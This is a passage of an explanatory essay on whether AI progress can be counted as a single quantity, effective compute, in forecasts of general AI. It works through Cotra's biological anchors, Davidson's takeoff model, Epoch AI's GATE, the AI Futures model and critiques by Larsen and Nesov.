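# Whether AI capability progress can be counted as interchangeable effective compute when forecasting general AI

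## What effective compute is and how it enters a forecast

Forecasts of general AI estimate when AI systems will be able to do nearly all of the intellectual work that people do. Forecasters can't directly measure how close current systems are to that point, so they track a quantity that seems to drive capability. Many use *effective compute*, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, multiplied by a factor that accounts for better algorithms and data. They estimate how much effective compute a general system would need and how fast the total is growing, then calculate when the total will reach that amount.

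Forecasts based on effective compute combine more chips, cleaner data and new ways of training models to reason into a single number. They then use that number as a proxy for general ability. Critics object that abilities are not interchangeable, because an AI can improve at mathematics without getting any closer to learning a job by doing it. Judging that objection requires a fairly precise definition of effective compute.

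### Two curves

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Large language models are trained in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text and code. In post-training, the developer trains it further for particular uses, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

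More training compute has usually gone with better models, but GPT-5 is an exception. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5 and concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A forecaster who counted only training operations would have recorded a decline from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

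The correction is easiest to see on a graph. Put the logarithm of training compute on the horizontal axis, so that each equal step to the right is a tenfold increase, and put capability on the vertical axis. Models of different sizes that share one method lie along a rising line. Now suppose researchers find a better method, or better data. Models that use it lie along a second line, parallel to the first and to the left of it. Read horizontally, the gap between the lines is a saving, because the new method reaches the old level with less compute. Read vertically, it is an improvement, because the same compute now buys more capability. Epoch AI, whose newsletter sets out this picture, calls the horizontal shift the compute efficiency gain and defines:

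effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some score and the new one needs 10²⁵, the gain is 3. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using the new method then has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP relative to the old. More generally, if the old line is K = a + b log C, where K is capability and C is training compute, a method with gain g has the line K = a + b log(gC), which equals a + b log C + b log g. The gain multiplies compute, so their logarithms add. Forecasters therefore measure distance in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and add those from hardware to those from ideas.

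The usual technical name for g is the *compute-equivalent gain*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match the old method's performance with C operations. The simple formula assumes parallel lines, which means that f has the same value at every C. If the lines are not parallel, the gain depends on how much compute the developer uses.

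Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, fits the definition poorly even when the lines are parallel. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of its teacher's training compute, which looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency. But the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and Epoch AI notes that distillation does not make higher capabilities reachable at the larger budget. The horizontal gap between the lines still measures the compute saved in reaching a given capability, but the vertical gap no longer measures the capability gained at a given budget. A forecaster who multiplied a frontier training budget by thirty because of DistilBERT would therefore overestimate what that budget could produce.

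### Baseline, yardstick and scale

Calling a method "ten times more efficient" leaves out which earlier method it is compared with, what result it reaches more efficiently, and at what scale of training. Any of these can change the number substantially.

Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it displaced. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a higher level that takes more compute to reach. They also argue that a series of models can appear to improve exponentially against one baseline and not at all against another. Applying a published gain to a different baseline or a larger model therefore assumes that the gain stays the same.

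The yardstick is the measure on which two models count as equally capable. Researchers have long used log loss for this. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a log loss (which it calls log-perplexity) on the company's own code of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is about 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the other model. That difference looks small compared with the difference in what the two models can do.

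Log loss also misses some improvements. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, raises capability drastically without lowering the loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, sit close together on OpenAI's graph. The compute-equivalent gain from reasoning therefore depends on the measure. It is about 1, meaning no gain, when measured by log loss, but roughly 10 for early reasoning models on GPQA and MATH, two benchmarks of hard science and mathematics questions, according to an estimate that Epoch AI lists.

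Forecasters of general AI mostly prefer measures closer to useful work. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks. Another is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR timed human experts on a set of tasks, then found the task length at which a given AI succeeds half the time. The horizon was around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and for leading models it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current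 set.

Effective compute has no defined value until forecasters choose a yardstick for it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, makes this point in a 2026 update to its forecasts and adds that treating training compute as one number that determines capability seems "increasingly fraught".

### Endpoints

A forecast also needs a well-defined event to forecast. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, roughly means AI that can do almost everything, and that is too loose to date. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median answer was 2047 on one definition and 2116 on another. The AI Futures forecasters mostly work with narrower milestones:

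- An Automated Coder is AI for which the leading AI company would sooner give up its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher can fully automate AI research and so make human researchers unnecessary. Besides coding, this takes research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work.
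- An artificial superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice the margin that separates the best humans from the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Some older forecasts are instead about transformative AI, which they define as AI whose impact on the world is at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

Only the last two of the four milestones in the list are general. An Automated Coder, for example, might be a poor lawyer. The AI Futures model mainly tracks how far AI can automate and speed up AI research, and its developers describe its step from there to general ability as very rough. This adds uncertainty to their dates for the two general milestones, but not to their date for the Automated Coder.

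### From effective compute to a date

Given a unit and an endpoint, the forecast is simple arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that the training compute of leading models grows 4-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year, or about 1.08 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 12 ≈ 1.08). If the endpoint is five orders of magnitude above today's best models, the field reaches it in 5 ÷ 1.08, or about 4.6 years. With growth in training compute alone, it would take 8.3 years.

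Neither growth rate is far from published estimates. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year in the compute budgets of notable models, and 3-fold is the central estimate for pretraining efficiency in one of the studies that Epoch AI collects. Other studies in the same collection arrive at 6-fold, 10-fold or 20-fold, with wide error bars, partly because developers often do not disclose training compute and partly because benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend. The author of Epoch AI's review guesses 10-fold a year once post-training counts, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Holding compute growth at 4-fold and the distance at five orders of magnitude, that interval alone does this to the date:

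| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 0.90 | 5.5 |
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 1.08 | 4.6 |
| 10-fold | 40-fold | 1.60 | 3.1 |
| 50-fold | 200-fold | 2.30 | 2.2 |

The distance matters just as much. At 12-fold growth, each extra order of magnitude costs about eleven months.

Working forecasts add detail to both parts of the division, the distance in effective compute and its rate of growth. They let growth vary, since shortages of chips, energy or investment could slow it and AI that helps with AI research could speed it up. They have estimated the distance in several ways. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, converted expected algorithmic progress into the same unit, and arrived at a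 median date of 2050 for transformative AI. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE model kept that kind of requirement and added the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the tasks in AI research and AI that can do all of them. The AI Futures model of December 2025 replaced the brain comparison with METR's time horizons. It extrapolated them to the length its authors thought an Automated Coder would need, and used the corresponding effective compute as the requirement.

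By 2026 the AI Futures Project had come to regard time horizons as a weak anchor, because it was unclear what horizon, if any finite one, would correspond to an Automated Coder. It added two alternatives, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. One of the forecasters put uplift at 2 at the time of the update, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and set the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. In a simplified version of the uplift method, the excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The full model uses present uplift and its growth rate to calculate the level of effective compute that meets the definition of an Automated Coder. All three anchors gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs to each, and they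 concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### Three claims in one sum

The calculation that ended in 4.6 years depends on three separate claims about the world, and a person can accept one and reject another.

Multiplying 4 by 3 assumes that compute and algorithms can substitute for each other, so that only their product matters. A developer with a third of its rival's chips and a method three times as efficient would then match its rival's performance on the chosen measure. The assumption could hold for that measure but no others.

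Forecasters who apply a growth rate from one yardstick to an endpoint that requires many abilities assume that effective compute predicts all of those abilities. In symbols, each ability Aᵢ is an increasing function hᵢ(E) of effective compute E. The functions can differ, so the assumption allows a model to be far better at programming than at running a project. Two models with equal effective compute, however, must have the same strengths and weaknesses. The AI Futures Project builds a version of this assumption into its model by making ECI a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points.

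Finally, the figure of five orders of magnitude assumes that the endpoint corresponds to a single value of total effective compute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes a similar assumption. One of its parameters is the level of effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks in AI research and development, and another sets how much more growth is needed to raise that share from 50% to 73%. A forecaster can assume that such a value exists while being very unsure what it is. But the value might not exist, even if total effective compute predicts every ability. An ability might rise predictably with effective compute and then level off below what the endpoint requires, in which case no amount of growth would be enough to reach the endpoint.

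A forecast can treat progress as *fungible*, or interchangeable, when all three claims hold, so that a unit of effective compute gained anywhere can replace a unit needed anywhere else. Progress can also be partly fungible. For example, better data might substitute perfectly for chips in lowering log loss but do nothing for an AI's ability to learn on the job. Total effective compute would then be a sound basis for forecasting when AI will reach a certain log loss, but a misleading one for forecasting when it will match top experts at virtually everything.

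## The case for treating progress as one quantity

Forecasters who measure progress in effective compute generally accept that some abilities are much harder for AI than others, but they claim that a lack of compute has been the main obstacle to all of these abilities. Enough compute should therefore make each ability achievable, and they measure a better algorithm by how much compute it saves.

Part of the support is historical. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on its economic model of AI automation, quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who concluded in 2019 that, over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation had won out. *AI Timelines*, by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, records a 2023 debate in which the forecaster Ajeya Cotra made a similar argument. She said someone with no evidence could have given even odds on whether AI would become more interesting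 as compute grew or stay dull however much compute researchers had, because they were missing some deep insight. She thought the record since then should move people a long way towards the first possibility.

The main forecasting models turn this view into arithmetic, and they need interchangeability at different points.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Her formula for most of the estimates is:

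training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, meaning a second of experience at human speed. P is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The model needs K × P^α training examples. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much subjective time has to pass before a trainer can tell which of two similar models is doing better.

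Cotra estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and centred F ten times higher because she thought the designs of 2020 were less efficient than the brain. She centred P on about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. H was her largest source of uncertainty, and she considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

The formula can be used to estimate the cost of training a model with a given ability. Cotra's example is a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does, which she took to have a horizon of an hour. She guessed that it would need a brain between a bee's and a mouse's in size, with 10¹¹ operations per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the compute is 3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the prices she assumed, that came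 to $200 million. On this account, nobody had trained such a model by 2020 because it would have cost far more than it was worth, and the explanation does not require that the field lacked some principle of learning.

The example matters because learning on the job is one of the abilities that critics most often say compute cannot supply. Cotra agreed that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a human. She doubted that researchers would soon design such an efficient learning algorithm by hand, and expected them to get there by meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a model that has its own, better way of learning. Attempts at meta-learning had achieved little by 2020, which she attributed to models that were too small and horizons that were too short. Model size and horizon length are both quantities in the formula, so what looks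 like a different kind of ability is counted as a need for more FLOP.

But a general system needs many skills, and the formula takes only one horizon. Playing the strategy game StarCraft well, for example, takes reflexes, which a player uses constantly, and strategy, which plays out over a whole match. Cotra considered several ways of averaging such skills. In one of them, a share q of the training examples goes to one-second skills, the same share of the remainder goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which multiplies the compute requirement by about 150,000. Cotra reported that much of the disagreement over dates among the people she talked to seemed to come from different intuitions about this averaging.

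The averaging works even if practice at short tasks is less useful than practice at long ones. If little carries over from short tasks to long ones, the developer has to supply more long examples, which takes more resources. The framework can therefore handle abilities that are poor substitutes for one another, provided that each can be acquired with finite resources.

Cotra then combined six estimates, with these medians and weights:

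| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from infancy to peak productivity | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-scale model, typical horizon of half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-scale model, typical horizon of nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
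| Long-horizon network | Brain-scale model, typical horizon of a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | | Higher | 10% |

The final 10% covers, among other things, the possibility that training methods have a fundamental limit that more compute would not overcome. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case. She therefore allowed for a missing method, but gave it at most a 10% chance.

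All of these figures assume the algorithms of 2020, so Cotra also had to estimate how quickly better algorithms would lower them. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, reprints her reasoning. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not yet optimise directly for a transformative model, as they can for a benchmark. She added that halving the compute for such a model might require progress on several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

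This point from Cotra, who built the model, is close to the critics' objection. She treated it as a reason to lower the growth rate of a single quantity, instead of tracking vision, language and motor control separately and waiting for the slowest. The two treatments give similar dates if the problems advance at similar speeds, but different dates if one of them stalls.

### Davidson's model and GATE

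Cotra's framework has one threshold. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, also modeled the progress leading up to it. He defined AGI as AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He assumed that some amount of compute would have been enough to train it with the ideas of 2020, and that later ideas only reduce that amount. With 2020 algorithms, his best guesses were 10³⁶ FLOP for AGI and 10³² FLOP for AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. Interpolating between the two assigns a share of tasks to every level of effective compute.

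Davidson illustrated this with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Human tasks form a landscape, with arithmetic and chess on low ground and art and science on the peaks, and AI capability is a rising flood that covers the lowlands first. The peaks can be any height, so the image allows AI to be much better at some tasks than at others. But the water level is the same everywhere, and a larger data centre and a better algorithm both raise it across the whole landscape.

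Davidson's estimate of a four-order-of-magnitude gap between 20% and 100% of tasks is a judgement based on several weak clues. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make the gap about five orders of magnitude. A comparison of human brain sizes gives a smaller figure. A 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points, and if that relationship held over a tenfold increase, it would add about 120 points, which he thought enough to cross the gap. That implies a gap of one or two orders of magnitude, depending on how one converts brain size into training compute. He considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

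Davidson acknowledges that the second clue is weak. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a companion post, he writes that comparisons with brain size place intelligence on a one-dimensional spectrum and ignore the large advantages AI may have at some tasks and not others. He adds that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, mostly in farming, by methods that brought nobody close to automating the rest. AI could likewise automate 20% of today's tasks without bringing the other 80% close to automation. His model can represent this only as a wider gap.

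He has one answer to the complaint that no single system will be good at everything. His definition lets AGI be many narrow systems working together, and he thinks his model fits this reading better. Under this reading, a coding model need not become a good lawyer, as long as the same effective compute would be enough to train a separate model for law.

The single unit also lets Davidson model feedback. Better software and more chips raise effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks, including some in AI research, and that improves the software again. Without automation, a simple version of the model crosses the four orders of magnitude in about 8 years. Adding realistic delays and bottlenecks to human research raises this to 12 years. Adding automation lowers it to 5, and the median is 3 when he samples over his uncertainty about the inputs. A model that tracked progress in each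 ability separately would need to estimate how research feeds back into each one, and hardly any data exist for that.

Epoch AI built GATE to trace the economic effects of the same process. The paper calls effective compute a "sufficient statistic" for AI capabilities, a statistical term for a number that contains all the relevant information in a larger data set. If that is right, a forecaster who knows a developer's effective compute learns nothing more about its models' abilities by asking how the developer obtained it. *GATE* supports this with studies in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 9 to 16 months. Its developers judge that few other factors predict AI progress at scale as well as compute adjusted for better software.

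GATE also brings inference, the compute used to run a trained model, into the same account. A model that generates many candidate answers, or reasons for longer, can match a larger model that answers at once. GATE's formula is:

capability-relevant compute = training compute × ι^(1/m)

where ι is the factor by which the developer scales up inference and m is between 1 and 2. With m = 2, using 100 times as much inference on a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP makes it equivalent to one trained with 10³¹. But the developers put a ceiling on ι, because the techniques they reviewed can rarely shift the balance by more than a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that ceiling no further inference will do, and only a larger training run can automate the task. GATE therefore treats inference as interchangeable with training over a limited range and no further.

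GATE also sets an upper limit on how efficient software can become. Below that limit, doubling software efficiency adds exactly as much effective compute as doubling the number of chips. The developers acknowledge that their framework reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension, leaves out the supply and quality of data, and does not capture how the benefit of an improvement varies with scale. They accept these limitations to keep the framework simple enough to combine with a model of the rest of the economy.

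### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) praises this line of work but prefers METR's time horizons to the brain as a guide to how much effective compute general AI would require.

The model also moves partly away from a single ability by separating coding from research taste. In the model, an AI can automate all of a company's programming while it is still worse than the best human researchers at choosing experiments. The gap between the two skills affects how long it takes to get from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher.

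Coding and taste both improve as effective compute grows. The forecasters modelled coding in the most detail. They estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI had moved through the range of human performance on various other measures. They also correlated the two speeds of improvement across their simulations, so fast progress in one tends to come with fast progress in the other. The model implicitly takes progress in data to be proportional to progress in algorithms rather than modelling it separately. In a final, very rough step to general ability, the model assumes that the remaining human abilities follow.

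Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, gives reasons for expecting them to follow. He says that over the last ten years, deep learning has overcome one supposed limitation after another. He takes two of the remaining ones seriously, the lack of continual learning (learning from experience after training ends) and the large amount of data that models need, and would not be surprised if the field had come only a small part of the way to human level on either. But he doubts that automating AI research requires solving them. A company could pool what all its deployed agents learn, which might make up for each one learning slowly. Very large file systems and regular model updates might substitute for continual learning.

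Cotra expected that enough compute would produce a model that learns as people do. Kokotajlo instead expects that a large collection of current-style systems could do the same research without that ability, and that the ability would follow soon after research accelerates. His version needs the substitution to work only in AI research, which is narrower than the whole economy, but it then depends on that research to supply everything else general AI needs.

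With Eli Lifland's inputs, the forecasters' model gave a median of late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032 in his own forecast, mainly because the model may contain mistakes and leaves out data shortages. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. A forecaster can use effective compute for the central estimate and still widen the tail to allow for the possibility that it is the wrong thing to count.

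### Pachocki's argument from log loss

All of these models start from the inputs to training. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI argued from its results instead, proposing log loss, which he calls log-perplexity, as a shared benchmark for general intelligence.

He reasons that pretraining creates a model's abilities, and that prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning then draws them out. If so, skill at conversation and skill at mathematics have a common source, and better prediction should improve both.

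The history of OpenAI's models fits this description. GPT-3.5, with a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on the company's own code, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. Models below 0.8 showed what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, with the mathematical breakthroughs beginning at about 0.76. He finds it striking that one number describes such a wide range of abilities, and he expects it to stay useful for longer than ordinary benchmarks. Most modern benchmarks would have been meaningless for GPT-2, and GPT-4 had largely saturated those from GPT-2's day.

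If Pachocki is right, this is good evidence for the second assumption behind an effective-compute forecast, that one number predicts many abilities. It is weaker evidence for the third, that a forecaster can locate the endpoint on the scale. He concedes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these values. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but says he does not know what they will be. Someone who accepted his whole argument could predict that a model at 0.69 will be more capable than one at 0.76, but not whether the model at 0.69 could run a company.

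It is also hard to tell how much progress a given drop in loss represents. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.3, the same fall would have removed only about a quarter. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor.

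The evidence is also limited to a handful of models from one company, in chronological order, a weakness he does not discuss. The later models had lower losses, but their developers also had more compute, data and experience of post-training. Almost any quantity that rose steadily over those years would correlate with the same list of abilities. A better test would compare two models whose developers reached the same loss in different ways. Log loss does not measure chain-of-thought reasoning, so models with equal losses can differ a great deal in ability after post-training.

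Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, expressed partly in perplexity, that they will not cross until they can monitor their models well enough. Such limits can work as long as lower loss brings greater and less predictable capability, even if no one knows which capability comes next. He does not use the measure to forecast when general AI will arrive.

### The track record

Defenders also point to how well compute-based forecasts have aged. The earliest ones compared the speed of computers with an estimate of the operations a human brain performs per second. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists several of these and their successors:

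| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Forecast date | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | Moved to 2040 in 1999 |
| Ray Kurzweil | About 2000 | Late 2020s | |
| Shane Legg | About 2000 | Late 2020s | |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | 2050 | Moved to 2040 in 2022 |
| Tom Davidson | 2023 | 2040 | Late 2020s or early 2030s with newer inputs |
| Epoch AI (GATE) | 2025 | 2034 | |

Cotra's dates are for transformative AI, and the others are for AGI. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports the 2022 revision and says that her model itself gave about a 46% chance that enough compute would be available by 2050. Davidson's own report gives a median of 2043, compared with 2053 when Cotra's framework uses the same distribution of requirements.

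The AI Futures Model calls this record surprisingly good and singles out Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg for doing well compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said. Cotra agreed in the 2023 debate that Moravec was "looking super good". In her view, nearly everyone who had come close to predicting when AI would start to get interesting had reasoned from compute.

Cotra's and Davidson's dates now look too late, but Alexander argues that the reason favours their method. He cites a 2025 review by John Crox, who checked the forecasts' inputs against later data. The forecasters expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. They were nearly right about spending and chip prices but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting roughly 30% a year when it was around 200%. When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, it gave a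 date of 2030.

Correcting the growth rate brings the forecast forward by about ten years. Alexander puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold growth a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, covering that distance takes nearly 22 years and ends around 2042. At 10.7-fold growth, it takes a little under 12 years and ends around 2032. Alexander concludes that the model's structure was sound and that one bad input made the result wrong.

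*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the compute requirement is the hard part of the forecast, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Kokotajlo praised her framework but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates. Alexander defends her result by arguing that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes it. This shows that her average was not sensitive to the odder anchors, but not that it was right, which nobody can check before AGI arrives.

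The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected on different grounds. He expected a paradigm change that no one could describe as a multiplier on compute. Alexander answers that none had occurred by early 2026. The closest was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but he considers that change too small to count, and it affected a quantity Cotra was not measuring. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, by Holden Karnofsky, argues that most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerns assumptions about how developers will build transformative AI, which Cotra's report explicitly does not make.

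Karnofsky also defends a more modest use of the method, which is to limit the range of plausible dates, as the title of his *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* indicates. An outer limit relies on weaker assumptions about effective compute than a median does. It requires some amount of compute to be sufficient, and it still holds if a cleverer method produces general AI sooner. But it fails if general AI requires an ability that no affordable amount of compute could produce.

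### Whether good dates vindicate the unit

Moravec's first forecast for general AI failed, and none of the others has yet come true or clearly failed. When defenders call a forecast date good, they mostly mean that it is close to what well-informed forecasters now expect. Many of those forecasters use descendants of the same models, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the date is right.

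The early successes are also weak evidence for effective compute in particular. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg compared the raw speed of computers with that of the brain. Cotra later added the conversion of algorithmic progress into an equivalent amount of compute, and the conversion rate turned out to be the least accurate input. Alexander explains the error by arguing that measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between an easy task and a hard one, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task. This explanation excuses the forecast but weakens effective compute as a unit. If the same years of research are equivalent to ten times as much compute on one task as on another, their value in compute depends on the task.

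Steady growth makes the problem worse because it makes rival explanations harder to tell apart. If training compute and efficiency both grow at constant rates, an ability that depends on effective compute will improve steadily, but so will one that depends on compute alone, on experience with post-training, or on the number of people in the field. A forecaster who extrapolates any of these will get similar dates as long as all these inputs keep growing together.

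One method in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* supports this case without measuring ability. It extrapolates revenue at frontier AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing roughly 4.1-fold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That date is close to those from the updated compute models, and the method makes no assumption about whether algorithms can stand in for chips or coding for research taste.

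Effective compute is tested when its components, physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, move in different directions. GPT-5 is one such case, because OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, and counting algorithms as well as operations clearly helps explain its performance. But this explanation can be circular. Researchers calculate a compute-equivalent gain from performance on a chosen measure, so if they include that gain in effective compute, the total will always match performance on that measure. The total is evidence for interchangeability only if it also predicts abilities that were not used to calculate the gain.

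The medians in the 2023 debate show how much depends on this assumption. Asked when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people could do entirely remotely at the time, Kokotajlo gave a median of 4 years, Cotra 13, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, 40. Kokotajlo and Cotra both accepted the compute-based framework and differed mainly over how much compute was required. Erdil gave a 50% chance that, thirty years later, he would think a model like Davidson's had captured all or most of what mattered. According to Habryka and colleagues, he said that if he were sure of the framework, he would more or less share Cotra's forecast. His median was later largely because of the other 50%, which covered the possibility that scaling does not lead to general AI, in which case he saw no other clear path to it.

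## The case that abilities are not interchangeable

Several people share Erdil's doubt that more effective compute must lead to general AI. Some dispute how forecasters calculate effective compute, while others accept the calculation but deny that it measures how much progress remains before general AI. Together they question three steps: multiplying compute by efficiency, using the product to predict every ability, and giving general AI a single value on that scale.

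### An undefined conversion rate

Thomas Larsen, who writes for the AI Futures Project, came to the subject through company safety policies. OpenAI had promised to test its models for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute more than doubled, but did not define effective compute. Anthropic defined it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning, and proposed to track it through measures such as loss on test data. Larsen objected that Anthropic had not specified which techniques belonged to the baseline, what model size to use for the comparison, or how to treat post-training methods that make a model more useful without lowering its loss.

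These omissions can greatly change the answer. Suppose an old design is near its limit on some test, so that ten times as much compute adds only 0.05 points, and a new design scores 0.3 points higher with the same compute. To catch up, the old design would need 0.3 ÷ 0.05 = 6 more orders of magnitude of compute, so the 0.3-point difference counts as a compute-equivalent gain of one million. Larsen's example is the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, which could count as a millionfold gain at very large scale if the LSTM's results had stopped improving, even if the real difference in capability was small. Adding those six orders of magnitude to a trend would more than cover the five orders that remained before general AI in the earlier example.

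Larsen mainly disputes the multiplication, since there is no factor to multiply by until someone states the test, the baseline and the scale. He also expected effective compute to become harder to define as AI systems moved further from pretrained language models. A new system might reason better than its predecessor but recall facts less well, so its effective compute would be higher on a reasoning test and lower on a recall test.

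Larsen proposed that companies use test scores directly, for example by running their full safety evaluations after every 5% gain on a simple benchmark. A benchmark is easier to game than a count of operations, but he pointed out that a company could game effective compute too, by making a model do badly on the test used to calculate it. One reader asked why regulators should not just count actual operations. Larsen answered that two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in capability if one uses a better algorithm, and that a safety threshold should follow the risk. He therefore agreed that algorithmic progress has to be counted somehow.

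Larsen credits the argument mainly to conversations with Eli Lifland, who later helped build the AI Futures Model, which relies on effective compute. The argument and the model conflict less than they seem to, because a safety policy needs a stricter measure than a forecast does. The policy needs a number that outsiders can check and that a company cannot shift by choosing a convenient test. A forecaster can pick one test and one baseline, state them, and accept some error. The objection is more damaging to a forecast that applies a growth rate measured on one test to a requirement estimated on another.

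### Gains that do not multiply

Stating the test does not help much if the test that matters keeps changing. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a farm that grows 100 apples, 100 oranges and 100 pears. Apple production rises tenfold in one year, orange production in the next, and pear production in the year after that. Multiplying the three gains gives a thousandfold increase, but the total harvest grows only tenfold, from 300 pieces of fruit to 3,000. Growth in the total also slows each year, from 4-fold to 1.75-fold to 1.43-fold, even though production of one fruit rises tenfold every year.

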